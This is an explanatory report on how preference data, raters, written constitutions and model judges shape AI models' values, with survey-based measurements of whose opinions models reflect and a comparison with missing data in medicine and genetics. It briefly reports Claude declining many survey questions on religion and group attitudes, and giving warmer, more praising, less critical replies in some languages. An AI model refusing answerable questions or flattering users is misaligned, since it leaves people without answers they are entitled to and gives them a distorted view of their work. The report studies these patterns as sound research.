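When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring words in both groups, by 3.7 to 2.3 for the Llama-based models and 5 to 0 for the Gemma-based models. The underlying language models, including base models with no assistant training, showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words.

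Public reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed only during roughly the first third of training. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, the two models became close only with about 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the other two with the largest dataset.

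A large company may have enough data to overwrite a difference like this. Meta had 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, more than ten times the largest set in these runs. Smaller projects often have far fewer. But volume may not always be enough. Christian and colleagues also tested a pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons and still found a striking gap. However, the developers of that pair used a method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

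The experiment also tested only one-word answers, so it doesn't show how much these differences would affect longer replies, such as a condolence message. It does suggest that in a data desert, a reward model's scores depend on what the underlying language model learned and on votes on other subjects. This would be the case for funeral prayers, for example, if no annotator had ever compared two of them.

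### Who rated, and what the developer did with the ratings

The experiments so far used survey answers, existing datasets or artificial preferences. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings from 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, and trained models on the ratings of different groups. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

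About three participants rated each response, and on average their ratings differed for 85% of responses. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. Ratings for emotional awareness were higher among conservative participants than liberal ones, and higher among Black participants than White ones.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. In separate runs, they converted the five-point ratings to coarser scales, combined them in different ways or replaced DPO with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. The table shows the differences between the scores, and the researchers describe a difference of 0.01 as one percentage point.

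| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or only the majority's | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |

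Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had even stronger effects than the raters' demographics, which holds for two of the three choices in the table. The third, the rating scale, had an effect of 0.044, within the range of 0.035 to 0.049 for demographics. It looks larger in the paper because the researchers report it as a 22% improvement but report the differences between groups in percentage points.

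Keeping all ratings may have worked better than using the majority's partly because it gives the model more examples, about three per response instead of one. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves one per response, worked almost as well as keeping them all. The majority vote may have done worse because it discards how far apart the raters were, and three people using a five-point scale often have no majority.

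Black and conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. One possible reason is that generous ratings leave less contrast between good and bad responses. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, may judge emotional awareness more as White and liberal participants do. The researchers checked its scores against expert judgments and found 85% agreement. They did not ask each group to rate the model trained on its own feedback, so the results show that the groups' ratings produced different models but not whether any group got the model it wanted.

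The study also covers a narrow range of people and subjects. Both countries are rich and Western, 68% of participants were White, and all the prompts concerned gender. Rater effects could be larger where populations differ more. Even so, if a developer recruited a more diverse panel but kept only the majority's judgments, much of what the new annotators contributed could be lost.

These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues and of Bhatia and colleagues. Preference data can move a model's values when the candidate responses differ in those values and the votes between them are lopsided. Liu and colleagues set up both conditions, and the skew grew. Ordinary datasets often lack responses that differ in values, so a model's existing leanings persist regardless of who votes. Ali and colleagues used prompts and responses that were likely to divide people, and the choice of raters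 made a small but consistent difference.

All four experiments used fairly small models and public or purpose-built data. Commercial preference data could contain more contrast, particularly if a company collects comparisons on contested subjects. Outsiders can't check that data, so they can't tell how much of a commercial model's lean comes from its annotators.

### Written principles and model judges

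Annotators also lose influence when a developer writes down what it wants and has a model apply it. In Constitutional AI, written principles guide the model when it rewrites answers to produce SFT examples and later when it judges pairs of answers. If SFT mostly determines a model's stances, the rewriting may matter more than the judging. Annotators who only compare answers have no influence on the rewriting, whereas the people who write the principles influence both stages.

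Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a long description of the character and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. The company calls the document a crucial part of training and reports that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Claude's Constitution*, the document's own page, calls it the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and states that all other guidance and training should be consistent with it. This would include any instructions the company gives to annotators. In Coyne's terms, the annotators would be extending the designers' judgment rather than exercising authority of their own.

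It therefore matters who wrote the constitution. According to Anthropic, many people inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models. Carlsmith (2026) says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that he helped write it. The authors have also drawn political criticism. Sibarium (2026) examines the ethicists who shaped the document in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, an article for the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*.

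Ali and colleagues object that Constitutional AI bypasses human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance. If a developer writes a principle telling the model to leave out religion unless the user mentions it, the developer doesn't learn how many people would disagree without asking the public for input. A survey of annotators at least records that 10% of them preferred the prayer.

But written principles have the advantage that outsiders can read them, unlike annotators' private votes. Sibarium could write a critical article about Claude's constitution because Anthropic published it. A devout reader can search a published document for its treatment of religion and complain about what she finds. Companies don't disclose who the annotators for current commercial models are, so nobody could write a comparable article about them.

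However, a reader can't predict a model's behaviour from the document alone. Anthropic chose to explain its intentions and reasons at length and rely on what it calls "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". The broader a principle is, the more its effect depends on how the model interprets it. An instruction to respond with care, for example, leaves much more room for interpretation than a rule to include a prayer only on request.

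Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value that might come up. The company analysed 300,000 real conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary between models and languages. It placed these values on four scales, each running between two groups, such as emotional warmth and rigour. The company explains that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to training its character, along with many other fine-tuning decisions. Designers make those decisions too, but readers of the constitution can't see them.

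Using a model as the judge also tends to remove disagreement from the data. Suppose that 60% of people would prefer one of two condolence messages. A reward model trained on a large panel's votes would score the preferred message ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points, higher than the other. If a judging model picked that message 99 times out of 100, the gap would be 4.6 points. The labels would look much cleaner, but they would turn a close call among people into a near-certainty. By the measure of effective contributors introduced earlier, a dataset labelled entirely by one model has a single contributor, however many comparisons it holds.

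The judging model went through pretraining and SFT, so it can carry the kinds of leaning that Christian and Bhatia and their colleagues measured. Judges built on Gemma and Llama might therefore produce somewhat different preferences from the same principles, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

A model's leanings can spread even through data that have nothing to do with values. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models, each leaning toward one of two opposing groups, answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on these teachers' answers alone. In every combination of test, training method, pair of groups and smaller model, the model trained on the first teacher's answers agreed more with that teacher's group than the model trained on the second teacher's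 answers did. The gap also appeared on opinion questions that the teachers' training had not covered.

Models now write much of the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Even if a developer removes every political question from model-written examples, a model trained on them may pick up some of the political views of the model that wrote them. The developer would have to test the new model's opinions to find out, because the examples would look normal.

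AI feedback also makes data deserts harder to see. When a developer relies on people, a shortage of religious believers or Hausa speakers shows up as missing responses, if someone records who took part. A judging model labels every pair it is given, in any language. If the pairs were funeral prayers, the finished dataset would have no gaps to show that no believers had been consulted.

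## Whose opinions aligned models express

Outsiders can't see who gave the feedback used to train a commercial model, so researchers study the model's answers instead. They usually give it questions from an opinion survey and measure how closely its answers match those of different groups of people. In this research, a model's "opinions" are the answers it gives.

### Measuring the distance

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew surveys of Americans. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, both nationally and in 60 demographic groups.

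The comparison takes the order of the answers into account, because "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. The researchers used the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least movement of probability needed to turn one set of shares into the other, counting each step between neighbouring answers as 1. For a question with N answers, the agreement score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

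and the researchers average it over all the questions. A score of 1 means that the two sets of shares are identical.

Suppose 40% of a group answers "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always gives the group's most common answer has a distance of 1 and scores 0.67. A model that picks one of the four answers at random has a distance of 0.5 and scores 0.83. The random model scores higher, even though it uses no information about the group, because the score measures how closely a model matches the spread of the group's opinions.

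### Results from 2023 and 2024

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 demographic groups were closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Base models came closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. All the models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

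The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT were young and educated, like the groups whose opinions OpenAI's models matched best. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this resemblance doesn't prove a link, because the annotators and data used for OpenAI's commercial models are not public. AI21's model was also trained on feedback, but it still behaved like a base model.

The table shows the scores of one OpenAI base model and one later model trained with feedback.

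| Group | Base model (davinci) | Feedback-trained model (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model matched liberals less well than the base model did, and it counts as more liberal only because its score fell further for conservatives. Scores fell for everyone partly because this model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it expressed approval of President Biden 99% of the time, which no group of real Democrats would do. The liberal lean is modest, since the 0.06 gap between its scores for liberals and very conservative people corresponds to less than a fifth of the distance between adjacent answers on a four-answer question.

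Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their GlobalOpinionQA dataset has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested an Anthropic model, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model's answers were also far more concentrated on one option than people's were. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

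Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. To see where in training a model might come to favor some countries' opinions, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared open models at different stages. They used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries had answered. Meta's Llama 2 base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, while the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The gap in agreement between Americans and Jordanians also grew in Americans' favor, from 0.3 to 4.5 points, but the gaps with Germans and Australians did not change significantly.

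The other three chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied showed similar trends, even though their preference data came from GPT-4 rather than people. A model can therefore move towards American opinion without new American annotators.

Ryan and colleagues also found that models understood some kinds of English better than others, a disadvantage that an opinion survey would not reveal. They gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game and asked for the secret word. Base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian players. Supervised fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy by 29 points for American players, 20 for Nigerian players and 15 for Indian players.

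*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, later updated to include GPT-4o) compared five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories on Inglehart and Welzel's two scales of values, using the ten survey questions that define the scales. GPT-4o was closest to Finland and Andorra and farthest from Jordan and Libya. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. Their positions on the scale from traditional to secular values varied more, with no trend over time.

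### When random answers look representative

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from an American census survey, on subjects such as sex, income and health insurance. The models tended to choose the answer labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models' choices were spread almost evenly, whatever the question. On average, the models' answers were no closer to those of the American population than to an even spread.

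A model that answers almost at random will seem to represent whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained why the models seemed close to particular groups, including on the opinion surveys earlier researchers had used.

The objection is most damaging to OpinionQA's results for base models. These models may score as close to people with low incomes only because these people's answers are more evenly spread. One hint of this is that ada, a very small base model, matched every income group and every political group better than the other eight models did, though it is unlikely to understand American opinion best.

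This problem does less damage to the results for feedback-trained models. Santurkar and colleagues changed the order of the answers and reached the same conclusions, and a model that puts 99% of its probability on one answer is not guessing. But if a base model's answers are close to random, the change from base model to chat model doesn't show that training replaced one group's opinions with another's, because the chat model may be the first version to give consistent answers.

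Other assumptions behind these tests are doubtful. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three of them and found significant problems with the survey-based approach. The three assumptions are that a model's cultural leaning doesn't depend on the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. OpinionQA's results conflict with the second, since OpenAI's generally liberal models agreed with conservatives on religion.

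### Asking the reward model

A reward model is closer to the preference data than the finished assistant is, so it might show more clearly whose preferences the data contain. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used seven public reward models to score every possible answer to survey questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with people's answers. The ranking of groups by how well their answers matched was fairly consistent across the models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education.

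This is nearly the opposite of the liberal, educated lean in OpenAI's models, but it may be another effect of evenly spread answers. If a reward model scores one of two answers 0.2 points higher, the conversion gives that answer a probability of 55%, while a gap of 2.2 points gives it 90%. The same answer scores higher in both cases, but the smaller gap will match a divided group better. Americans with incomes below $30,000 ranked high both for Yang's reward models and for OpinionQA's base models, as this explanation would predict.

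Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided the conversion by using answers that PRISM's participants had rated. They checked how often nine reward models preferred the same answer of each pair as the participant did. For each trait, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, which ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for location, and 1 to 6 for gender. Differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models, differences by location and by religion for eight, and differences by education for only two.

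The religion figures probably overstate the problem, since the gap between the best and worst of several groups can be large by chance when some groups are small. PRISM's participants also rated answers to their own prompts. If people in one region asked more questions that produced closely matched answers, any reward model would match their choices less often, even if they had the same tastes as everyone else. Still, participants chose between actual chatbot answers, which is the task that reward models learn, so the results are better evidence that these models serve some groups worse than others than a reward model's answers to a survey would be.

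### How models value lives

In one study, models ranked American lives below those of people in several other countries, which does not fit a simple Western tilt. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, including different numbers of lives in different countries. From these choices they estimated how much value, or utility, a model gave to N lives in country X, using the curve

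U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where a and b are numbers fitted separately for each country. The curves imply an exchange rate between countries. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones.

The same study found that most models had similar preferences across 150 US policy proposals, and the researchers describe this as consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. A model can therefore share liberal Americans' political views without valuing American lives highly.

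The formula can turn a slight preference into an extreme exchange rate. Suppose a is the same for two countries, and b is 0.23 higher for one of them. If a is 1, the exchange rate is e^0.23, or about 1.3 to 1. If a is 0.1, it is e^2.3, or about 10 to 1. A small a means that the model barely responds to the number of lives, so a ratio of 10 to 1 could reflect either strong favouritism or weak favouritism combined with a small a.

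The choices were also forced, so the model had to pick one outcome even if it would otherwise have called all lives equal. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly, but argue that forced choices reveal values that direct questions miss. They also tested whether the estimated utilities predicted free-text answers to questions such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. This is far better than chance, but choosing a painting is very different from, for example, advising on how to allocate disaster relief.

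Another test produced a very different ranking of countries. Ryan and colleagues had Starling, a public reward model, score answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Starling ranked the United States second, and its rankings closely followed American opinion in Gallup polls. But the language model that developers had trained with Starling's scores produced rankings that resembled its base model's rather than Starling's, probably because such questions rarely came up in preference training.

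### The same model in different languages

When Durmus and colleagues asked a model questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, its answers did not become most similar to those of the languages' speakers. Its answers in Russian were still closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

Newer models' answers also vary with language. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models. The models rated how important and positive sensitive topics are for society on a scale from 0 to 100. Arabic prompts shifted the scores in broadly similar directions across models, but Chinese prompts produced relatively high scores for homosexuality from both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which is hard to explain as an imitation of Chinese public opinion. The post's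 stated limitations are that it covers only four languages and that translation may change the meaning of a question.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a model's moral judgments in several languages with surveys of people in different countries. The model's answers varied between languages but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. The Argument, an online magazine, likewise found that models tend to give liberal, secular answers even in languages whose typical speaker disagrees. Models often refused to say whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else, but those that answered typically agreed strongly that they should, compared with only 12% of people in the World Values Survey.

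In some cases the language does shift answers in line with cultural differences that earlier research found among people. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged the same description of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English. The grieving woman might therefore be more likely to hear about a counsellor if she wrote in English, though that may or may not serve her better.

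Anthropic's July 2026 analysis of Claude's values, the largest study of real conversations, concerns tone more than opinions. It covered only conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, and drew equally on three models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values appeared in each conversation, and the researchers looked for groups of values that tended to appear together. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

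Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and requests for evidence. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality. This difference could matter more to them than Claude's position on abortion.

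The study doesn't show whether speakers of these languages want this difference. Warmth may suit the conversational norms of Hindi, or Hindi speakers may be getting weaker criticism because Claude has less training data in their language. Anthropic doesn't know which, or how much of the variation is desirable. The study's four scales capture only 15% of the variation in values. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the company also couldn't fully rule out language bias in the labels, which came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet labeled the same sentence as warmer in Hindi than in English, that would produce some of the same results.

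### Surveys and advice compared

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) took 55 World Values Survey items on which countries differ widely and put each to Claude Sonnet 4 both as a survey question and as a request for advice. Few people ask an assistant to rate homosexuality from 1 to 10, but a parent might ask for advice about a son who has just come out.

In the survey, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least with those of Libya and Pakistan. The United States came 14th. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave nearly the same answers. Letter bias can't easily explain these answers, because they were consistently permissive or egalitarian even though the scales ran in different directions. For example, Claude gave homosexuality the highest score for acceptability and parents beating their children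 the lowest.

Pourdavood claims that Claude holds positions that "no human population holds". On 31 of 47 items, Claude's answers fell outside the range of averages for 90 countries. But this compares a single respondent with averages. The most accepting country averaged 9.02 out of 10 on homosexuality, so anyone there who answered 10, as Claude did, was also outside the range. On the overall scale of self-expression values, Claude scored 1.88 and Denmark 1.87. Claude's answers resemble those of the many Danes who are consistently liberal.

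The advice leaned the same way. A Claude model rated the position implied by each reply, and a human coder agreed closely with a sample of its ratings. About 61% of replies presented several views but favoured one, and 30% gave a clear recommendation, rising to 80% on gender and family. Only 3.5% of replies left the answer to the user's own culture or values.

Telling Claude where the user lived made little difference. Pourdavood added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" for each of 12 countries. For the 11 countries with survey data, 15% of replies moved towards the country's average view, 10% moved away and 75% didn't change. These shares are a better measure than the average effect, which Pourdavood reports as close to zero. The average is misleading because some scales run from permissive to strict and others the reverse, so consistent shifts towards a country's views can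 cancel out.

Tao and colleagues found a larger effect when they told GPT-4o to answer as an average person from a given country. Its average distance from the country's real values fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and for Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But this instruction makes the model imitate a Jordanian, whereas under the other it advises one. The imitation can also be poor. When GPT-4o answered as a Finn, its distance from Finland's values rose from 0.20 to 2.43. When Durmus and colleagues told their model to answer as a Russian would, it called sex between unmarried adults immoral 74% of the time, compared with 31% of actual Russians.

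The best-supported skew is models' lean towards self-expression values, especially tolerance and personal choice on sexuality and gender. It appears in survey answers and advice, in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the free-text answers of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues compared. Pourdavood attributes it to Claude's constitution, but OpenAI's models lean the same way without one. "Western" describes this lean better than "American", since northern Europe is usually the closest match. Models' agreement with people also varies by religion within countries. OpinionQA's models matched frequent worshippers poorly, and the reward models that Li and colleagues tested agreed with some religious groups more than others.

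Finer claims depend much more on the test. Which American group a model most resembles can depend on how researchers turn its output into probabilities. The size of the lean depends on whether they compare the model with individuals or with national averages, and the exchange rates for lives depend on using a forced choice and a logarithm. Refusals also vary with the test. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to complete a survey, the share of questions that Claude declined to answer rose from 15% to 44%, mostly on religion and attitudes to other groups. When Claude did answer, its opinions were almost the same, but many users who asked those questions would have received a refusal instead.

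## What missing data has done in medicine and development

Opinion surveys can show that a model's answers are closer to Danish views than to Jordanian ones, but not that the difference has harmed anyone. Researchers in medicine and development statistics have worked with incomplete data for longer, and can often measure the harm it does. For example, a biopsy can show whether a model missed a skin cancer, and a household survey can show how poor a village is.

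*Health data poverty*, a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, named the medical problem and defined it as the inability of individuals, groups or populations to benefit from a discovery or innovation because of a scarcity of data. Because the definition depends on lost benefit, a group can be rare in a dataset without being data-poor, as long as what doctors learn from other people also holds for its members. Similarly, people missing from preference data cause an error only if they would have chosen differently from the people included.

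### Where the patients come from

In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) summarize their survey of 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic models on American patients. They could tell where the patients came from in 56 of the studies. Of these, 22 included patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York, while 34 states appeared in none. According to Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the summary, about 60% of the studies relied solely on those three states, where about a fifth of Americans live.

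The researchers counted studies rather than patients and did not test the models in other states. A broken wrist probably looks much the same on an X-ray in Ohio as in California, so some of these models may work well everywhere. Kaushal and colleagues worry because geography correlates with diet, exposure to dangerous chemicals and many unknown factors, any of which could make a model less accurate elsewhere.

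Medical AI models seem to perform worse outside the places where they were built. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of medical AI in clinical use, covering about 210,000 patients. In the country or city where they were built, the models were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% for clinicians judging the same cases. In other places, the models were right 74.1% of the time and the clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the drop could be due to different equipment or a different mix of diseases, as well as to differences between patients.

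Among the studies that reported a location, 95.1% took place in high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none in low-income ones. The largest shares were in China (28.7%) and the United States (18.9%). In both countries, patients came mostly from affluent regions or cities.

Chen and colleagues are somewhat reassured by a "performance parity paradox", in which AI loses its advantage over clinicians in under-represented groups but is not significantly worse. The evidence for parity is weak. In lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%. That gap could be serious, but only about eight studies came from those countries, too few to tell whether it was due to chance. A shortage of data can therefore make a model fail and also make the failure harder to detect.

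Public datasets have similar gaps. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 94 open collections of eye images, of which 34 came from Europe and one from sub-Saharan Africa. For 74% of the collections, nobody had reported patient demographics, so a developer could not check whom the images represented.

Paik, Hicklen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Digital Determinants of Health* that people who cannot get health care cannot contribute health data, so they are missing before anyone assembles a dataset. The researchers classed only two of the 67 original studies in their review as evaluating clinical outcomes. Most of the evidence is about models' accuracy, and a less accurate model does not always lead to worse treatment.

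### Genetic risk scores

The clearest measurements come from genetics. A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects in genome-wide association studies, which look for variants that are more common in people with the disease or trait. *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* (Martin, Kanai and colleagues, 2019) reports that people of European descent made up about 79% of participants in such studies but only 16% of the world's population.

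Martin and colleagues used European data to build scores for 17 traits, including body measurements and blood tests, and tested them on people of different ancestries in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Accuracy was lower than for Europeans by a factor of 1.6 for Hispanic and Latino Americans, 1.7 for South Asians, 2.5 for East Asians and 4.9 for Africans. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* cites the same work as showing a 78% reduction for African ancestries, a factor of about 4.5. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but on either figure the scores lose most of their accuracy for this group.

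This can happen even if a variant has the same effect in everyone. Under standard assumptions, a variant with frequency f that shifts a trait by β per copy accounts for

2f(1 − f)β²

of the trait's variance. If 30% of the gene copies in one population and 3% in another carry the variant, it accounts for about seven times as much variance in the first. A study there is much more likely to find it, and a study in the second would need about seven times as many people to have the same chance. If the variant is absent from a population, no number of participants from that population will reveal it. Navoly, in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*, gives the example of a variant that raises the risk of heart failure. Researchers found it in a study of more than 260,000 Japanese people and could not have detected it in European participants alone.

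Association studies also tend to find markers rather than causes. A marker is a variant that people usually inherit together with the one that affects the disease. The strength of this link differs between populations, so a marker that tracks the cause closely in Britain may track it poorly in Nigeria.

Martin and colleagues tested whether low accuracy outside Europe reflects biology rather than missing data by running association studies of the same size in Britain and Japan, covering the 17 traits and five diseases. Scores built from each country's data predicted better for people from that country, so European genomes are not simply easier to predict from. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Japanese participants were hospital patients and the British ones were healthier than average. Both sets of scores predicted poorly for people of African descent, as one would expect if neither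 study had sampled people like them.

The imbalance has persisted. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) put the European share of participants at 90.53% in mid-2025. The share may not have risen since Martin and colleagues' count, because such figures count a person again each time a study uses their data. Part of the imbalance comes from this reuse, as researchers keep returning to the UK Biobank because it is large and accessible. A dataset's influence depends on how easy it is to use as well as how many people it includes.

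Representation seems to be improving by some measures. *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* reports that the median number of ancestry categories in studies of cardiovascular disease nearly tripled in four years, as researchers drew more participants from databases linked to health records. But a study can add a category with only a few hundred people, and health records leave out people who rarely see a doctor. *Broadening Genetic Representation in Biomedical Research Data*, a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that roughly half of the data in the US government's All of Us programme comes from people of non-European descent.

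A shortage of genetic data can leave patients with inconclusive test results. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a study of genetic testing for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Testing found a variant that causes or probably causes the disease in 29.0% of White patients but only 18.4% of patients from under-represented minorities. Results were inconclusive for 24.6% of White patients and 39.8% of minority patients. Some of the difference in detection could be real, if the causes of the disease vary between groups. The extra inconclusive results are more directly a data problem, because laboratories struggle to interpret variants they have seldom seen.

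The groups with the most data do not always get the best predictions. In another study that Pomales-Matos and colleagues describe, scores for congenital heart disease were more strongly associated with the disease in South Asians than in Europeans, although the association was again weakest in people of African ancestry. Counting how many people from each group are in the data helps identify where a model may fail, but someone still has to test the model on those groups.

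### Skin disease

Skin images provide a more direct test of whether adding cases helps. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a public collection that includes many patients with dark skin and many uncommon diseases, with each diagnosis confirmed by pathologists from tissue. The researchers tested leading dermatology models on the collection and measured the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant case higher than a randomly chosen benign one, and guessing gives 0.5. The models' AUC was 29 to 40% lower than in their original tests, and both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. Training methods designed to make models robust did not correct the bias unless the training data were diverse.

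*DDI-CoCo* (2024) reproduced the gap between skin tones in models trained on an older collection, then trained the models further on the diverse images. That gap shrank, and so did the gap between lesions that stand out against the surrounding skin and lesions that don't. Part of what looks like a problem with dark skin may therefore be a problem with low contrast, which can occur on any skin.

Researchers also dispute how much skin tone matters. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found an AUC 0.07 lower for darker skin. This gap is large enough to delay some cancer diagnoses, but it is much smaller than the 29 to 40% drop on DDI, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 by 0.26 to 0.36. Most of a drop that large would need an explanation other than skin tone.

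*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports only a small skin-tone effect on DDI and argues that researchers should look at differences in the mix of diseases. A model trained mostly on common moles and melanomas will struggle in a clinic full of rarer conditions, whatever the patients' skin colour. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) supports this argument. It reports that a model adjusted to the expected mix of conditions reached dermatologist-level accuracy on a dataset it had not been trained on.

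Bayes' rule shows why this can matter so much. Suppose a condition makes up 1% of the training cases but 10% of a clinic's patients, and looks the same in both. The model should then multiply its odds for that condition by about 11. If it originally gave an image a 10% chance of showing the condition, it should now give the same image a 55% chance.

Both explanations could be true. DDI adds dark skin and uncommon diseases at the same time, so an improvement after training on it doesn't fully show how much each contributed. Developers of language models face a similar problem when a reward model's scores often differ from Nigerian users' preferences. Those users may have different tastes from the annotators, or they may ask about subjects on which the training data has few comparisons from anyone. Recruiting Nigerian annotators to judge the existing prompts would help only in the first case.

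### When the patients are in the data

Data on more patients would not have fixed the best-known case of bias in medical algorithms. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The study used one hospital's data on about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 White patients. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those above a threshold were automatically eligible for the extra care.

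Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Near the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had about 26% more chronic conditions. This happened because the developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but trained the software to predict health-care costs. American health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

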